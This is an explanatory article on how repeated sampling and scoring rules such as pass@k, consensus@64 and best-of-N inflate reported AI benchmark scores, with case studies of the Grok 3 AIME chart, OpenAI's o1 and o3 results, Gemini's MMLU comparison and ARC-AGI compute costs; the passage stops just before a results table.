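# Pass@k, best-of-N and consensus@64: how repeated sampling raises reported AI scores

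## How one model gets several scores

A benchmark tests AI models on a fixed set of questions or tasks, each with a known answer or a known way to check one. The result is usually a single percentage. AIME, a mathematics competition for American high-school students, is now used as a benchmark. It has 30 questions a year, and every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. HumanEval, another common benchmark, has 164 short programming problems, and a program counts as correct if it passes a small set of tests.

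A language model does not give the same answer every time. It writes token by token (a token is roughly a short word or part of one) and draws each token at random from the likely continuations. A setting called the temperature controls how often the draw strays from the likeliest token. One complete answer to one question is a *sample*. A second sample may differ from the first only in its wording, or it may end in a different answer. So on each question a model has some probability p of being right, and whoever runs the benchmark has to choose how many samples to take and how to turn them into a score. That procedure is the *scoring rule*. Taking more samples uses more *test-time compute*, the computation that goes into answering as opposed to training. (Longer reasoning within one sample uses more of it too.)

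The choice of rule can change a score substantially. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) reported three HumanEval results for Codex-S, an OpenAI programming model, in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*. With one sample per problem, the model solved 37.7% of the problems. When the researchers drew 100 samples per problem and kept the one with the highest average token probability, it solved 44.5%. At least one of the 100 samples was correct for 77.5% of the problems.

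### One sample: pass@1

pass@1 is the chance that a single sample is right, averaged over the questions. Nobody picks anything, and a user who puts each question to the model once gets, in the long run, this rate of right answers.

A model's score varies by chance from one run to the next. AIME has 30 questions, so each one moves the score by 3.3 points. *Evaluation is All You Need* (2025) lists repeated runs of one mid-sized model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, on the 2024 exam. Some runs scored 60% and others 80%. The running average was 72.0% after five runs and 71.8% after 64.

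Evaluators therefore often draw many samples and report the average. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's report on its reasoning model, uses 64 samples for each AIME question and defines pass@1 as the fraction that are correct. Averaging over 64 samples makes the estimate steadier but doesn't raise it, because every wrong sample still counts against the model. The report also gives a cons@64 score, which grades only the most common answer among the 64 samples and tends to be higher. A note that a lab "used 64 samples" could describe either procedure, and the 2025 argument over the scores of xAI's model Grok 3 centered on this difference.

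### Any of k samples: pass@k

Under pass@k, k samples go in, and the question counts as solved if at least one of them is right. The marker, who has the answer key or the tests, decides. For a single question the chance that all k samples fail is (1 − p) multiplied by itself k times, so

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

Pass@k rises quickly with k. If a model gets a question right one time in five, its pass@5 on that question is 67.2% and its pass@64 is almost exactly 100%. Even if it gets the question right only 1% of the time, its pass@64 is 47%.

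A user generally could not get this result, because they would have 64 answers and no way to tell which is right. Chen and colleagues describe pass@k as the best of k samples picked by an oracle that knows the tests in advance. The exception is work with a reliable automatic check, such as a formal proof that a proof-checking program can verify. There the user can keep sampling until the check succeeds, so pass@k describes a result they can actually get.

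Estimating pass@k takes some care because nobody knows p. The direct way is to draw k samples and see whether any is right, but this is very noisy. A tempting shortcut is to estimate p from the samples at hand and put it into the formula. Chen and colleagues show that the shortcut comes out too low on average, and they propose another estimator. Draw n samples, with n at least as large as k, count the c right ones, and compute

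1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things out of n. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k samples that contain no right answer.

With n = 10, c = 2 and k = 5, there are 252 ways to choose five of the ten samples, and 56 of them include only wrong answers. The estimate is therefore 1 − 56/252, or 77.8%. Plugging p = 2/10 into the first formula, 1 − (1 − p)^k, gives 67.2%. This shortcut gives a lower result because the curve flattens as p rises, so overestimating p raises the result less than underestimating it by the same amount lowers it. These errors do not cancel over many questions, which makes the shortcut too low on average. On any one question, 77.8% may still be further from the truth than 67.2%, but the estimator that produced it is right on average, which is what a benchmark needs. The shortcut's error also shrinks as n grows,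 so a lab using it would look better just by drawing more samples.

The multiplication in the formula is justified only if the samples are independent, meaning that each is a fresh and complete attempt that does not draw on the others. *Beyond Pass@k* (Jiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes what happens when an evaluator forgets this and enters the number of unit tests in one attempt as n and the number of tests passed as c. An agent that passes 4 of 10 tests then gets a pass@5 of 97.6%, and one that passes 2 of 5 gets 100%, even though neither has finished the task.

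Guessing can also produce a high pass@k. Someone who picks at random on a question with four options is right a quarter of the time, and ten such guesses include the right option 94% of the time (1 − 0.75^10). *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of a model that writes a correct program in 50 of 200 samples, which also has a pass@10 of about 94%. Pass@10 alone therefore can't show whether a model was guessing. Blind guessing helps less on AIME, where 64 guesses among a thousand possible numbers would include the answer about 6% of the time. But a model that has narrowed the field to a few candidates will do far better without having solved the problem.

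To see how much of a pass@k score comes from this kind of luck, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, read the reasoning in 105 samples that had reached the expected answer on grade-school word problems. They judged over 90% of it sound, including on problems that the model rarely got right. This is reassuring for word problems with numerical answers, but it is little evidence about multiple-choice questions.

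Pass@k is useful to researchers. Le, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models*, report it with k up to 32 to measure how widely a model explores. Their training method compares a model's right and wrong samples on the same question. In the standard version of the method, the model learns nothing from a question if all eight samples fail, so for such work it matters a good deal whether any sample is right.

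Comparing one model's pass@k score with another's pass@1 can be misleading. *Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-1.5B scores 28.2% on AIME 2024 by pass@1 and 81.9% by pass@256. The second figure is higher than the 77.2% that a model from the same family, about twenty times its size, scores by pass@1. Scores also depend on the sampling temperature. Chen and colleagues found that one of their models did best at 0.2 for pass@1 and at 0.8 for pass@100, because higher temperatures give more varied samples, which are more likely to include a correct one. An evaluator can therefore choose a temperature that raises one score but lowers the other.

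### A vote among samples: consensus@k

Consensus@k (cons@64 when k is 64), also called majority voting or maj@k, scores a model on one answer per question, the most common among k samples. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) introduced the method under the name self-consistency. The evaluator draws k samples, each with its own written-out reasoning, discards the reasoning, and counts how often each final answer occurs. The evaluator uses the answer key only to mark the most common answer, not to select it.

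A user can also sample a model k times and take the most common answer, at k times the price, as long as a program can compare the answers. This works for numbers and multiple-choice letters, but essays would need a further rule for deciding when two of them agree.

Wang and colleagues raised the score of Google's PaLM-540B on GSM8K, a grade-school mathematics benchmark, from 56.5% to 74.4% by voting over 40 samples per question. The lower figure comes from taking the most likely token at every step, which is not quite pass@1 but serves as the same kind of baseline. The researchers hypothesized that correct lines of reasoning lead to the same answer even when they differ, while mistakes lead to many different answers. Voting similarly raised the AIME 2024 score of DeepSeek's R1-Zero, an experimental forerunner of R1, from 77.9% at pass@1 to 86.7%.

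Majority voting doesn't check whether an answer is correct. As k grows, each answer's share of the votes approaches the probability that the model gives it, so the vote converges on the model's most common answer. More samples therefore push the chance of success towards 100% if that answer is right, even where p is only 30% or 40%, and towards zero if it is wrong. With enough samples, consensus@k approaches the share of questions on which the model's most common answer is right, a limit that *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) calls the modal ceiling.

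The choice of metric can reverse a ranking. Suppose model X has a 45% chance of answering any question correctly on each independent attempt, while model Y always solves 60% of the questions and never solves the rest. Y leads on pass@1, 60% to 45%. X leads on pass@2, which counts a question as solved if either of two attempts is correct, by about 70% to 60%.

| Scoring rule | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
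| pass@1 | 45% | 60% |
| pass@2 | 70% | 60% |
| pass@64 | nearly 100% | 60% |
| consensus@64, X's errors scattered | nearly 100% | 60% |
| consensus@64, X's errors all on one wrong answer | about 21% | 60% |

Y scores higher than X with one sample. With two samples and an oracle, X is already ahead, and with 64 votes X gets almost everything right, because the correct answer gets about 45% of the votes, far more than any single wrong answer. No rule improves Y's score, since its samples on a given question are either all right or all wrong. In the last row, X instead gives the same wrong answer each time it errs on a question. That answer gets 55% of the votes on average and usually wins, so voting cuts X's score by more than half.

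Real models fall somewhere between X and Y, and pass@1 does not show where, so no formula can convert a published pass@1 into a pass@64 or a cons@64. For example, putting Y's average of 60% into 1 − (1 − p)^64 gives almost 100%, but Y's true pass@64 is 60%.

### A selector: best-of-N

In best-of-N, the model generates N samples and a selector picks one to submit. The selector may be a test suite, another language model acting as judge, or a reward model, which developers have trained to score answers. The 44.5% for Codex-S is a best-of-100 score with a crude selector, the model's own token probabilities. A user who has the selector can obtain a best-of-N result. With a perfect selector, the score equals pass@k with k = N, so interpreting a best-of-N score requires knowing how good the selector was and whether it used information a user would not have.

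Imperfect selectors set a limit that no amount of compute removes. Say 20% of a model's samples on some question are right, and the selector accepts every right answer but also 10% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 samples it accepts 20 right ones and 8 wrong ones. Someone who resamples until the selector accepts will end up with a right answer in 20 of 28 cases, or 71%. After five attempts the figure is 58%, where pass@5 would be 67%. After a thousand it is 71%, where pass@k would be 100%. In general, if the selector accepts a share a of the right answers and a share b of the wrong ones, the limit is

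a·p / (a·p + b·(1 − p)).

The limit rises with p, so it is lowest where the model is weakest. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured these quantities for programming. They used HumanEval's original tests as the selector and a much longer list of tests to check which accepted programs worked. For Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, they put p at 87% on easy problems and 13% on hard ones, and the original tests accepted a quarter of the wrong programs. By the formula above, endless resampling would then end in a right program 96% of the time on the easy problems and 37% on the hard ones.

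Stroebl and colleagues found that, across model families, weaker models wrote more programs that passed a short list of tests but failed a longer one. Some of these models could not match a single sample from GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts. More attempts can also make the outcome worse if wrong programs do harm. When a wrong program was assumed to do four times as much harm as a right one did good, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models compared, because the easy problems are solved early and later accepted programs are mostly for hard ones. Stroebl and colleagues selected programs using tests written by people, which few users have, and left open how tests written by a language model would compare.

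### What thousands of samples add

Brown and colleagues made the classic measurement of the gap between pass@k and what a selector can achieve. On five benchmarks in mathematics, formal proof and programming, they drew up to 10,000 samples per problem, or 250 on SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs where each attempt is expensive. "Coverage", their word for pass@k, kept rising as the number of samples grew by four orders of magnitude. For Gemma-2B, a very small Google model, coverage on competitive programming problems rose from 0.02% with one sample to 7.1% with 10,000.

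On SWE-bench Lite, an open DeepSeek model rose from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with repeated attempts. The paper compares the 56% with the best single-attempt result of the time, 43%, although the two scores follow different rules. The benchmark's own grading tests identified the successful attempts. The software's developers wrote those tests along with the fix, so a programmer with an unfixed bug does not have them yet.

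Two of the benchmarks, both made up of mathematical word problems, had no automatic check, so Brown and colleagues tried three ways of selecting an answer: a plain vote, a reward model, and a vote weighted by the reward model. On MATH, the harder of the two, Llama-3-8B-Instruct rose from 82.9% at pass@100 to 98.44% at pass@10,000. Over the same range, the selector that improved most went from 40.50% to 41.41%. The selectors levelled off at several hundred samples according to the paper's abstract, and at about 100 according to its main text. By either figure, the thousands of samples after that barely improved the answers a user would receive.

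Later work has mostly confirmed this picture and explained why it holds. In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) trained their own models at Apple, with up to 17 billion parameters, and again found that coverage on programming problems follows a regular curve, in which the negative logarithm of pass@k falls as a power of k. They also found that it falls faster for models with more training compute. This does not quite match the results of Brown and colleagues, who found that curves within a model family had much the same slope and were only shifted sideways.

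*When More Sampling Hurts* uses the term "identifiability gap" for the set of problems that a model can solve but whose correct solutions it cannot pick out. It attributes the stall in majority-vote accuracy to the modal ceiling, the limit that arises because voting selects the most common answer. A correct answer that appears in one sample out of a thousand raises pass@1,000 but does not change the most common answer.

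The gap also appears outside mathematics. *ScaleDiag* (2026) tested four models on finding the correct point to click in a screenshot. An oracle choosing among eight samples raised their accuracy by 5.1 to 11.0 points over a single answer. A selector that a user could run, which takes the most central of the eight points, changed accuracy by between −1.4 and +0.3 points. Voting is also difficult in free-form writing, where answers rarely match exactly. *Test-Time Scaling for Open-Ended Reasoning at Small Model Scale* (2026) instead groups answers that mean roughly the same thing and submits a representative of the largest group, but on open-ended text this did no better than a single sample.

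## Grok 3 and the comparison of voted with single answers

In February 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI launched Grok 3 and a smaller, cheaper version, Grok 3 mini. Both had a "Think" mode that made the model reason at length before answering. xAI tested this mode on that year's AIME, whose second half had come out only a week earlier. A new exam is better evidence than an old one, because developers have had little chance to train on it. Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025), whose *MathArena* project runs models on mathematics competitions soon after the problems are published, found that many models scored 10 to 20 points higher on AIME 2024 than their 2025 results and the scores of human contestants would predict.

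In *Grok 3 Beta* (2025), the written announcement of February 19, xAI reported that Grok 3 (Think) had scored 93.3% on AIME 2025 "with our highest level of test-time compute (cons@64)". That score came from a vote among 64 answers to each question. The argument was about a chart in the announcement that compared Grok 3 with other companies' models. According to the AI news outlet Data Phoenix, xAI put 93.3 for Grok 3 and 90.8 for Grok 3 mini beside 86.6 for o3-mini-high, which is OpenAI's small reasoning model o3-mini at the highest of its three effort settings. Both of xAI's figures came from votes. The 86.6 was a pass@1 score from MathArena, which has each model answer every question four times and averages the results.

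xAI had also published pass@1 scores for its own models, so most of the comparison can be filled in:

| Model | pass@1 | cons@64 |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini-high | 86.6% | not reported |
| Grok 3 mini (Think) | 82% | 90.8% |
| Grok 3 (Think) | 77.3% | 93.3% |

The headline comparison used the right-hand column for xAI's models and the left-hand column for OpenAI's. The order reverses on pass@1, the only scoring rule with results for all three models.

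Grok 3's vote got 28 of the exam's 30 questions right, and o3-mini-high averaged 26, which makes the advertised lead two questions. With single answers Grok 3 averaged about 23 and Grok 3 mini between 24 and 25. (The mini model's 90.8% is not a whole number of questions, so xAI presumably averaged several votes.)

Differences this small could partly be due to chance. Balunovic and colleagues report a 95% confidence interval of roughly 81% to 93% for o3-mini-high. Grok 3 mini's 82% is inside that range, so its lower pass@1 score may be due to chance, but Grok 3's 77.3% is below the range.

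Voting also reverses the order of the two Grok models. The mini model scores almost five points higher than Grok 3 on single answers but 2.5 points lower on voted answers. Grok 3 missed nearly seven of the 30 questions on average in a single sample, but its most common answer across samples was right on 28.

The other scores in the table are not enough to work out o3-mini-high's missing voted score, because the gain from voting varies from model to model. Voting added 8.8 points to Grok 3 mini's score and 16 to Grok 3's, so o3-mini-high could plausibly have gained the 6.7 points it needed to match Grok 3.

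### The argument over the chart

An OpenAI employee objected in a post on X that xAI had compared its models' scores from voting among 64 answers with o3-mini-high's single-answer score. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, replied that xAI was only doing what OpenAI had done in its own charts.

He had a point about the format. When OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model, o1, in *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), it drew each bar with a solid part for pass@1 and a shaded part on top for a vote of 64. OpenAI (2025) used the shading again when it announced o3-mini in January 2025, a few weeks before the Grok 3 launch. It wrote that o3-mini at high effort outperformed o1 on AIME 2024, and that the gray shaded regions showed majority votes with 64 samples.

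The reply to Babuschkin, which Data Phoenix also makes, is that the January chart showed voted scores for OpenAI's older model, o1, and the new model beat it with single answers. o3-mini-high scored 83.6%, only 0.3 points above OpenAI's earlier figure of 83.3% for o1 with a vote over 64 answers. But o1 scored only 74.4% on single answers, so o3-mini-high was 9.2 points ahead of it on pass@1.

That inference doesn't work for xAI's chart, because a new model scored by a vote over 64 answers can beat a rival scored on one answer through voting alone. Judging by xAI's own pass@1 figures, this happened on AIME 2025. OpenAI also mixed scoring rules, but in a way that made its own claim harder to establish.

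Readers could also miss the shading. Two months before the launch, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert called the meaning of the shading in OpenAI's charts "a common missed detail" in Interconnects' *OpenAI's o3* (2024). *Grok 3 Scales Up*, a news summary based on xAI's video demonstration, described the extra computation behind the higher Grok scores as "unspecified".

Lambert's own complaint about the Grok 3 chart was different. In Interconnects' *Grok 3 and an accelerating AI roadmap* he wrote that, without exact details of the shaded regions, nobody knew the inference cost of each model, meaning what it costs to run the model to get its answers. Replacing every vote with a pass@1 score would not fix this, because a single answer can be cheap or expensive too. MathArena's results for o3-mini on AIME 2025 show how much that matters:

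| o3-mini's effort setting | pass@1 on AIME 2025 | Average cost of one run through a competition |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 48.3% | $0.34 |
| Medium | 76.7% | $0.92 |
| High | 86.7% | $1.92 |

All three are single-answer scores for the same model, and the highest is 38 points above the lowest. The 86.6 in xAI's chart therefore also depended on extra computation, though it came from longer reasoning instead of more samples.

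When Balunovic and colleagues later tested Grok 3 mini at high effort, one run through a competition cost about $0.34 on average, less than a fifth of the price of o3-mini-high. The ratio is rough because the averages cover slightly different sets of competitions. At those prices, a vote of five would cost slightly less than a single o3-mini-high run, and a vote of 64 would cost about $22, some eleven times as much as that run. A comparison at equal cost might therefore have favored Grok 3 mini, but xAI reported a vote of 64 rather than one of about five.

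In its Grok 3 announcement, xAI wrote that Grok 3 mini "reaches a new frontier in cost-efficient reasoning" and cited 95.8% on AIME 2024, but did not name the scoring rule in that sentence. If the figure came from a vote among 64 answers to each problem, it is poor evidence of low cost.

### Votes and single answers in other launches

OpenAI's o1 announcement in September 2024 shows the same practice in a more careful form, with one lapse. On AIME 2024, o1 averaged 74% with one sample per question, 83% with a vote among 64, and 93% when a learned scoring function ranked 1,000 samples and OpenAI submitted the top one. All three figures stand together in one sentence, each with its method. An appendix gives pass@1 and cons@64 for o1, for its preview version and for the older GPT-4o, so a reader can compare any two of them on the same rule. (The main text gives GPT-4o 12%, which matches neither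 of its scores in the appendix, 9.3% and 13.4%.)

The lapse is in the opening sentence, where OpenAI wrote that o1 "places among the top 500 students in the US" on the exam. That ranking depends on a score of 13.9 out of 15, which o1 reached with 1,000 samples. With one sample it averaged 11.1. Students submit one set of answers and have no scoring function to choose among a thousand attempts, so the single-sample score would have been the natural one to compare with theirs. Babuschkin could have made a better case by citing this claim instead of the o3-mini chart.

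The announcement includes a similar result from programming. A version of o1 with further training scored 213 points at the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics under the contest's limit of 50 submissions per problem, using a selection method to choose which programs to submit. Choosing at random would have averaged 156. With 10,000 submissions per problem and no selection, the score was 362, above the threshold for a gold medal. OpenAI said plainly that this score came from relaxing the rules, so no contestant could have earned a medal that way. It shows what the model could produce when the contest's own grader picked out the successes.

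The appendix also shows that the gain from voting is unpredictable. On AIME, voting over 64 answers added 8.9 points to o1's score. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, it added 0.7 points, and on the biology questions alone it lowered the score by 0.8. The preview version of o1 gained five points on GPQA Diamond, which moved it from four points behind o1 on pass@1 to slightly ahead on cons@64.

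Google had made a comparison closer to xAI's in December 2023. Its report *Gemini* (2023) introduced Gemini Ultra and compared its score of 90.04% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, with the previous best, GPT-4's 86.4%. GPT-4's score was five-shot, meaning that the model answered each question once after seeing five example questions with answers. For Gemini Ultra, Google sampled 32 answers to each question with written-out reasoning and used the most common answer if enough of them agreed. Otherwise it used a single answer given without written-out reasoning. Google set the required level of agreement using a separate portion of the benchmark's questions.

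The report's results table, unlike xAI's chart, has no empty cell:

| Model | Five-shot, one answer | 32 samples with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Ultra | 83.7% | 90.04% |
| GPT-4 | 86.4% | 87.29% |

Gemini Ultra leads with 32 samples and GPT-4 leads with single answers, each by about 2.7 points. Moving from single answers to 32 samples raised Gemini Ultra's score by more than six points and GPT-4's by less than one. Some of that gain may come from the written-out reasoning, which also differs between the two methods. Google could fairly say that Gemini Ultra was the better model when both had 32 samples. The text instead compared Gemini Ultra's 90.04% with 32 samples to GPT-4's 86.4% with single answers, which made the lead look about a point larger and left out that GPT-4 won on single answers. Google's other claim, that Gemini Ultra was the first model to pass the human-expert level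 of 89.8%, also holds only with 32 samples.

Elsewhere in the report, a mismatched comparison enlarged Gemini Ultra's lead but did not change which model was ahead. Google wrote that Gemini Ultra had beaten the previous best model by more than five points on MMMU, a set of college-level questions about images. That compares Gemini Ultra's score when voting over 32 answers, 62.4%, with GPT-4V's score on single answers, 56.8%. When both models were scored on single answers, Gemini Ultra led by 2.6 points.

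Two scores calculated by the same rule are still not comparable if other conditions differ. In *Introducing o3 and o4 mini*, OpenAI reported that o4-mini scored 99.5% on AIME 2025 on pass@1 and 100% with a vote over eight answers. But the model could run Python, and OpenAI warned against comparing these results with those of models that had no tools. xAI later published AIME scores with Python for its next model, Grok 4. In *Evaluating Grok 4's math capabilities*, a review that xAI paid for, the research group Epoch AI objected that the exam's problems are meant to be solved by hand. One of the 2025 problems asks how many triples of whole numbers meet a certain condition. A short program can count them, but no model in the data Epoch AI used had solved the problem without running one.

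### How good Grok 3 was

At the launch, outsiders had no good way to check xAI's scores. *Go Grok Yourself*, a commentary from that week, complained that xAI had released only a handful of benchmarks, with no model card (the developer's description of a model and its testing) and no API (the interface evaluators use to run a model automatically). Lambert also noted that OpenAI had already announced clearly higher scores for its full o3 model, which was not yet available to the public.

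Balunovic and colleagues later measured Grok 3 mini at 81.7% on AIME 2025, almost exactly the 82% that xAI had reported for pass@1. On the Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament, held the same month, it scored 74.2% to o3-mini-high's 67.5%, although the margins of error overlap. *Grok 3 Scales Up* reports that in xAI's own results, Grok 3 mini in its usual mode also beat o3-mini-high on AIME 2024, GPQA and a programming benchmark. xAI thus had reasonable evidence, without any voting, that Grok 3 mini was about as good as o3-mini-high.

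xAI had not shown that Grok 3 led on AIME 2025. The 93.3% was a real score, and xAI had said how it obtained it. But to show a lead, xAI needed either a 64-answer vote score for o3-mini-high to compare it with, or a single-answer score for Grok 3 that beat o3-mini-high's.

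## o3 on ARC-AGI and scores bought with compute

In December 2024, OpenAI previewed its reasoning model o3 with a record score on ARC-AGI. The AI researcher François Chollet designed this benchmark to measure how well a system handles problems unlike any it has seen. In the original version, each task shows a few pairs of colored grids, and the same hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. People find most of these puzzles easy, but OpenAI's GPT-4o had reached only 5%.

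The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that Chollet co-founded, runs the benchmark and tested o3 itself. It published the results in ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). The main test used 100 "semi-private" tasks, which ARC Prize does not publish but does send to the companies whose models it tests. At OpenAI's direction, it ran o3 at two settings:

| | 6 samples per task | 1,024 samples per task |
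|---|---|---|
| Score | 75.7% | 87.5% |
| Tokens for all 100 tasks | 33.5 million | 5.7 billion |
| Tokens per sample | about 56,000 | about 56,000 |
| Time per task | 1.3 minutes | 13.8 minutes |
| Estimated cost per task | $26 | $4,560 |

Dividing 33.5 million tokens by 600 samples and 5.7 billion by 102,400 gives about 56,000 tokens per sample in both settings, so o3 did not reason at greater length in the high-compute setting. That setting used about 172 times as much compute, by ARC Prize's count, because it drew more samples. The time per task rose only about elevenfold, so many of the samples probably ran in parallel.

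Going from 6 samples to 1,024, or about 7.4 doublings, raised the score by 11.8 points, an average of 1.6 points per doubling. The total cost rose by about $453,000, or roughly $38,000 for each additional task solved. That is a poor return per dollar, but the extra samples cut the share of unsolved tasks by about half, from 24.3% to 12.5%. With only two settings, we can't tell whether the score climbed steadily or had already leveled off after about a hundred samples, as the selectors' scores did in Brown and colleagues' experiments.

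ARC Prize did not explain how o3 got from 1,024 samples to the answers it submitted. A vote or a learned selector could have chosen them. Chollet wrote that outsiders could "only speculate" about how o3 worked and guessed that a second model guided a search through possible lines of reasoning. The 87.5% is presumably not a pass@1,024 score, because the answers to the semi-private tasks were not public, so OpenAI could not have used them to pick out a correct sample.

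Chollet also pointed out that this kind of selection may work badly on unfamiliar problems. A system that writes a program for each puzzle can run the program on the example pairs and discard it if its answers are wrong. o3 reasoned in ordinary language, which a computer cannot run in the same way, so another model has to judge the reasoning and may misjudge it.

### The price of a model that was not for sale

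The dollar figures are estimates. OpenAI never released the version of o3 that ARC Prize tested, so ARC Prize multiplied its token count by the price per token of another OpenAI model. It used o1-pro's price in March 2025 and switched to o3-pro's in December 2025. The $26 and $4,560 in the table are based on the o3-pro price of $80 per million tokens.

One row of ARC Prize's table, for a run on public tasks, still implies a price of about $600 per million tokens and seems to be left over from March. At that price, the semi-private runs would have cost about $200 and $34,000 per task, and each additional task solved would have cost about $288,000. The cost ratio between the two settings is the same at any price per token.

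ARC Prize had also paid people to solve the puzzles, at about $5 per task. Even by the lower estimate, o3 with six samples cost five times as much as a person, and with 1,024 samples it cost about 900 times as much.

The public leaderboard admitted only systems that cost less than $10,000 to run, which kept developers from reaching first place just by spending more. The six-sample run cost $2,680 and ranked first, while the 1,024-sample run cost $456,000 and did not qualify. However, whether a run qualified depended on the estimated price per token. At $600 per million tokens, the six-sample run would have cost about $20,000 and also exceeded the limit.

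### Whether compute alone explains the score

Chollet argued in the ARC Prize report that compute alone did not explain o3's results: "You couldn't throw more compute at GPT-4 and get these results." In his view, older models could only retrieve and apply patterns they had learned, while o3 could combine them into a new procedure for a new task.

The scores mostly support him. With six samples, o3 scored 75.7%, which was already 70.7 points above GPT-4o's 5%. Repeated sampling on a large scale added only another 11.8 points, for a best result of 87.5%.

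There are some reasons for caution, though. Six samples of 56,000 tokens each are still a lot of computation for one puzzle. OpenAI had trained the tested model on 75% of ARC-AGI's public training puzzles, and ARC Prize had not tested a version without that training. Chollet cited no test of GPT-4 with 1,024 samples, so his claim about it is an inference, though a plausible one. A high score also did not strictly require a model like o3, since a large ensemble of low-compute programs from ARC Prize's competition could reach 81% on a separate private set.

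### The o3 that customers got

OpenAI released a model called o3 in April 2025 and confirmed that it was not the one from December. In ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025), the released model scored 41% on the semi-private tasks at low reasoning effort and 53% at medium. At medium effort it returned no answer for seven of the 100 tasks, which ARC Prize marked as wrong. It would have scored 60% if it had answered all seven correctly.

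At high effort, o3 answered only 37 of 100 tasks and got 82% of those right. ARC Prize kept this result off the leaderboard because the answers that came back first were more often correct, so the 37 tasks were probably easier than the rest. If the 63 unanswered tasks had counted as wrong, the score would have been about 30%.

The 53% is almost 23 points below the lower-compute December result. Less compute is one likely reason, since OpenAI told ARC Prize that the released model did not offer the December level of compute. But OpenAI had also changed the model, tuned it for chat and other products, and not trained it directly on ARC-AGI. The retest can't separate these causes. Whatever the cause, customers who chose o3 because of the 87.5% score could not buy that performance.

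Something similar happened with FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems from Epoch AI. OpenAI announced in December 2024 that o3 had solved more than 25% of them. When Epoch AI tested the released o3 in April 2025, it scored about 10%. Epoch AI suggested that OpenAI might have used a more powerful internal setup or more test-time compute. The two tests also used different sets of problems, 180 for OpenAI's and 290 for Epoch AI's, so the gap of about 15 points does not measure the effect of compute alone.

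### Sampling inside the product

In July 2025 xAI began selling parallel sampling as a product. xAI's *Grok 4* (2025) introduced the Grok 4 model and Grok 4 Heavy, which uses "parallel test-time compute" to consider several hypotheses at once. According to Weights & Biases' *xAI launches Grok 4*, Heavy is a multi-agent system that generates several solutions and chooses among them through a kind of group deliberation. This resembles best-of-N, with the model selecting from its own samples.

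xAI tested both on Humanity's Last Exam, which Scientific American's *New Grok 4 Takes on ‘Humanity’s Last Exam’* describes as 2,500 questions by nearly 1,000 experts, on subjects from classics to quantum chemistry. Grok 4 scored 25.4% on its own and 38.6% with tools such as web search and the ability to run Python. Grok 4 Heavy, also with tools, scored 44.4%. The tools therefore added 13.2 points and the parallel agents 5.8, and anyone who compared 44.4% with 25.4% would credit the agents with more than three times their effect. xAI's claim that Heavy was the first model to reach 50% rests on yet another figure, 50.7%, which covers only the questions without images.

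Subscribers can get the performance measured by Heavy's score, because the system chooses its answer without an answer key. But products like this make the term pass@1 ambiguous. Heavy gives the user one answer, but it may have generated many samples to produce it, and xAI did not disclose the number of samples in its announcement. xAI plotted results on the exam under the label "Pass@1 Accuracy", including a series marked TTC, for test-time compute.

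### Agent systems and ARC-AGI-3

Outside developers added compute differently, with software that makes a model revise its answer over several rounds. ARC Prize (2025) called these systems "refinement loops" and expected them to push AI reasoning further in 2026. Each round builds on the last, so the rounds are not independent samples and the pass@k formula does not apply to them.

The newest version of the benchmark, ARC-AGI-3 (Chollet, 2026), depends heavily on such software. A system enters unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions and has to discover the rules and the goal by acting. People could solve all the environments in testing, while the best AI systems scored below 1% in March 2026. The score depends on how many levels a system completes and how few actions it needs compared with people playing for the first time.

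Later that year NVIDIA announced that its agent system AVO had raised Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 from 30% to 100% on ARC-AGI-3. Further down in the post, NVIDIA warned against treating the difference as a measure of AVO's contribution. The 30% comes from ARC Prize's own test at high reasoning effort, reported in its *Claude Opus 5* (2026). NVIDIA used a different reasoning setting and ran AVO only on the 25 public environments, which any developer can study in advance. The public set may also be easier. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on it and 7.8% in ARC Prize's official results.

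Extra attempts at the games probably explain little of AVO's result, because wasted actions lower the score. AVO completed all 183 levels in 6,624 actions. VISTA, another agent system, had already completed the same levels with the same model in 7,542 actions, so AVO was not necessary for finishing them. AVO remembers what it has learned, sees the outcome of each action, and has a supervisor that redirects it when it gets stuck. NVIDIA did not test these parts separately. It also did not report a token count, so AVO may have considered many plans between actions.

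OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a cleaner experiment. ARC Prize's harness, the software that connects a model to the games, discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages when the history grew too long. OpenAI kept the reasoning and had the model summarize old messages instead. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public set rose from 13.3% to 38.3% with about a sixth of the output tokens, so more compute cannot explain the gain.

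OpenAI had an obvious interest in a higher score for its own model. ARC Prize replied, as The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports, that a standard setup without each provider's special settings keeps comparisons fair. Both positions are reasonable, and ARC Prize now reports two scores. Its standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. Its "provider adapter" also preserves the hidden reasoning and condenses long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these results for semi-private environments, with the cost of each run rounded here to the nearest $100:

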